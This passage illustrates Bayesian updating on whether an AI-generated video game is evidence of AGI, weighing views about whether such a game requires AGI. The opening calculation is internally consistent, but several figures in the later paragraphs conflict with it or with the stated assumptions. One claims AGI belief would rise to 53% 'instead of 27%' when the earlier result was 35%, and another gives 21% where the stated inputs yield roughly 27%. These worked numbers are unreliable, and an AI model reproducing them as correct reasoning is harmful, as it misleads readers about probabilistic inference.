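Most people aren't certain which view is right, so for them the game is also evidence about the views. Someone might give 30% to the first view and 70% to the third, with a 20% belief in AGI under either. Before the game appeared, its probability was 18% under the first view (0.2 × 0.9) and 66% under the third (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), so its appearance favours the third. This person's belief in AGI rises from 20% to 35%, while their belief that the game required AGI falls from 30% to about 10%.

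Anyone who thinks AGI is unlikely and the game impossible without it should be surprised to see the game, and one way to explain the surprise is that the game didn't require AGI. Their belief in the requirement can therefore fall, even though on the first view a finished game would prove AGI. If the same person had started with an 80% belief in AGI, the game would have been less surprising, and their belief in the requirement would have fallen only to about 27%.

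These numbers depend on what the AI achieves. If one system could make good games in any genre, as the Manifold question requires, someone who thinks joined specialist systems could make a whole game might lower the chance of this happening without AGI from 60% to 20%. Their probability of AGI would then rise to 53% instead of 27%. Cotra's low-quality visual novel would have almost no effect, since nearly everyone expects narrower systems to be able to make one.

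If the audit found that a person had chosen the rules and spent a year balancing them, the probability of such a game without AGI would be, say, 85%, almost as high as with AGI, and belief in AGI would rise only from 20% to 21%. Once the system exists, people can test it on unrelated work, such as learning a new job over several weeks. Those results would be better evidence of AGI than the game, and after seeing them, most people would learn little more about AGI from the game's sales.
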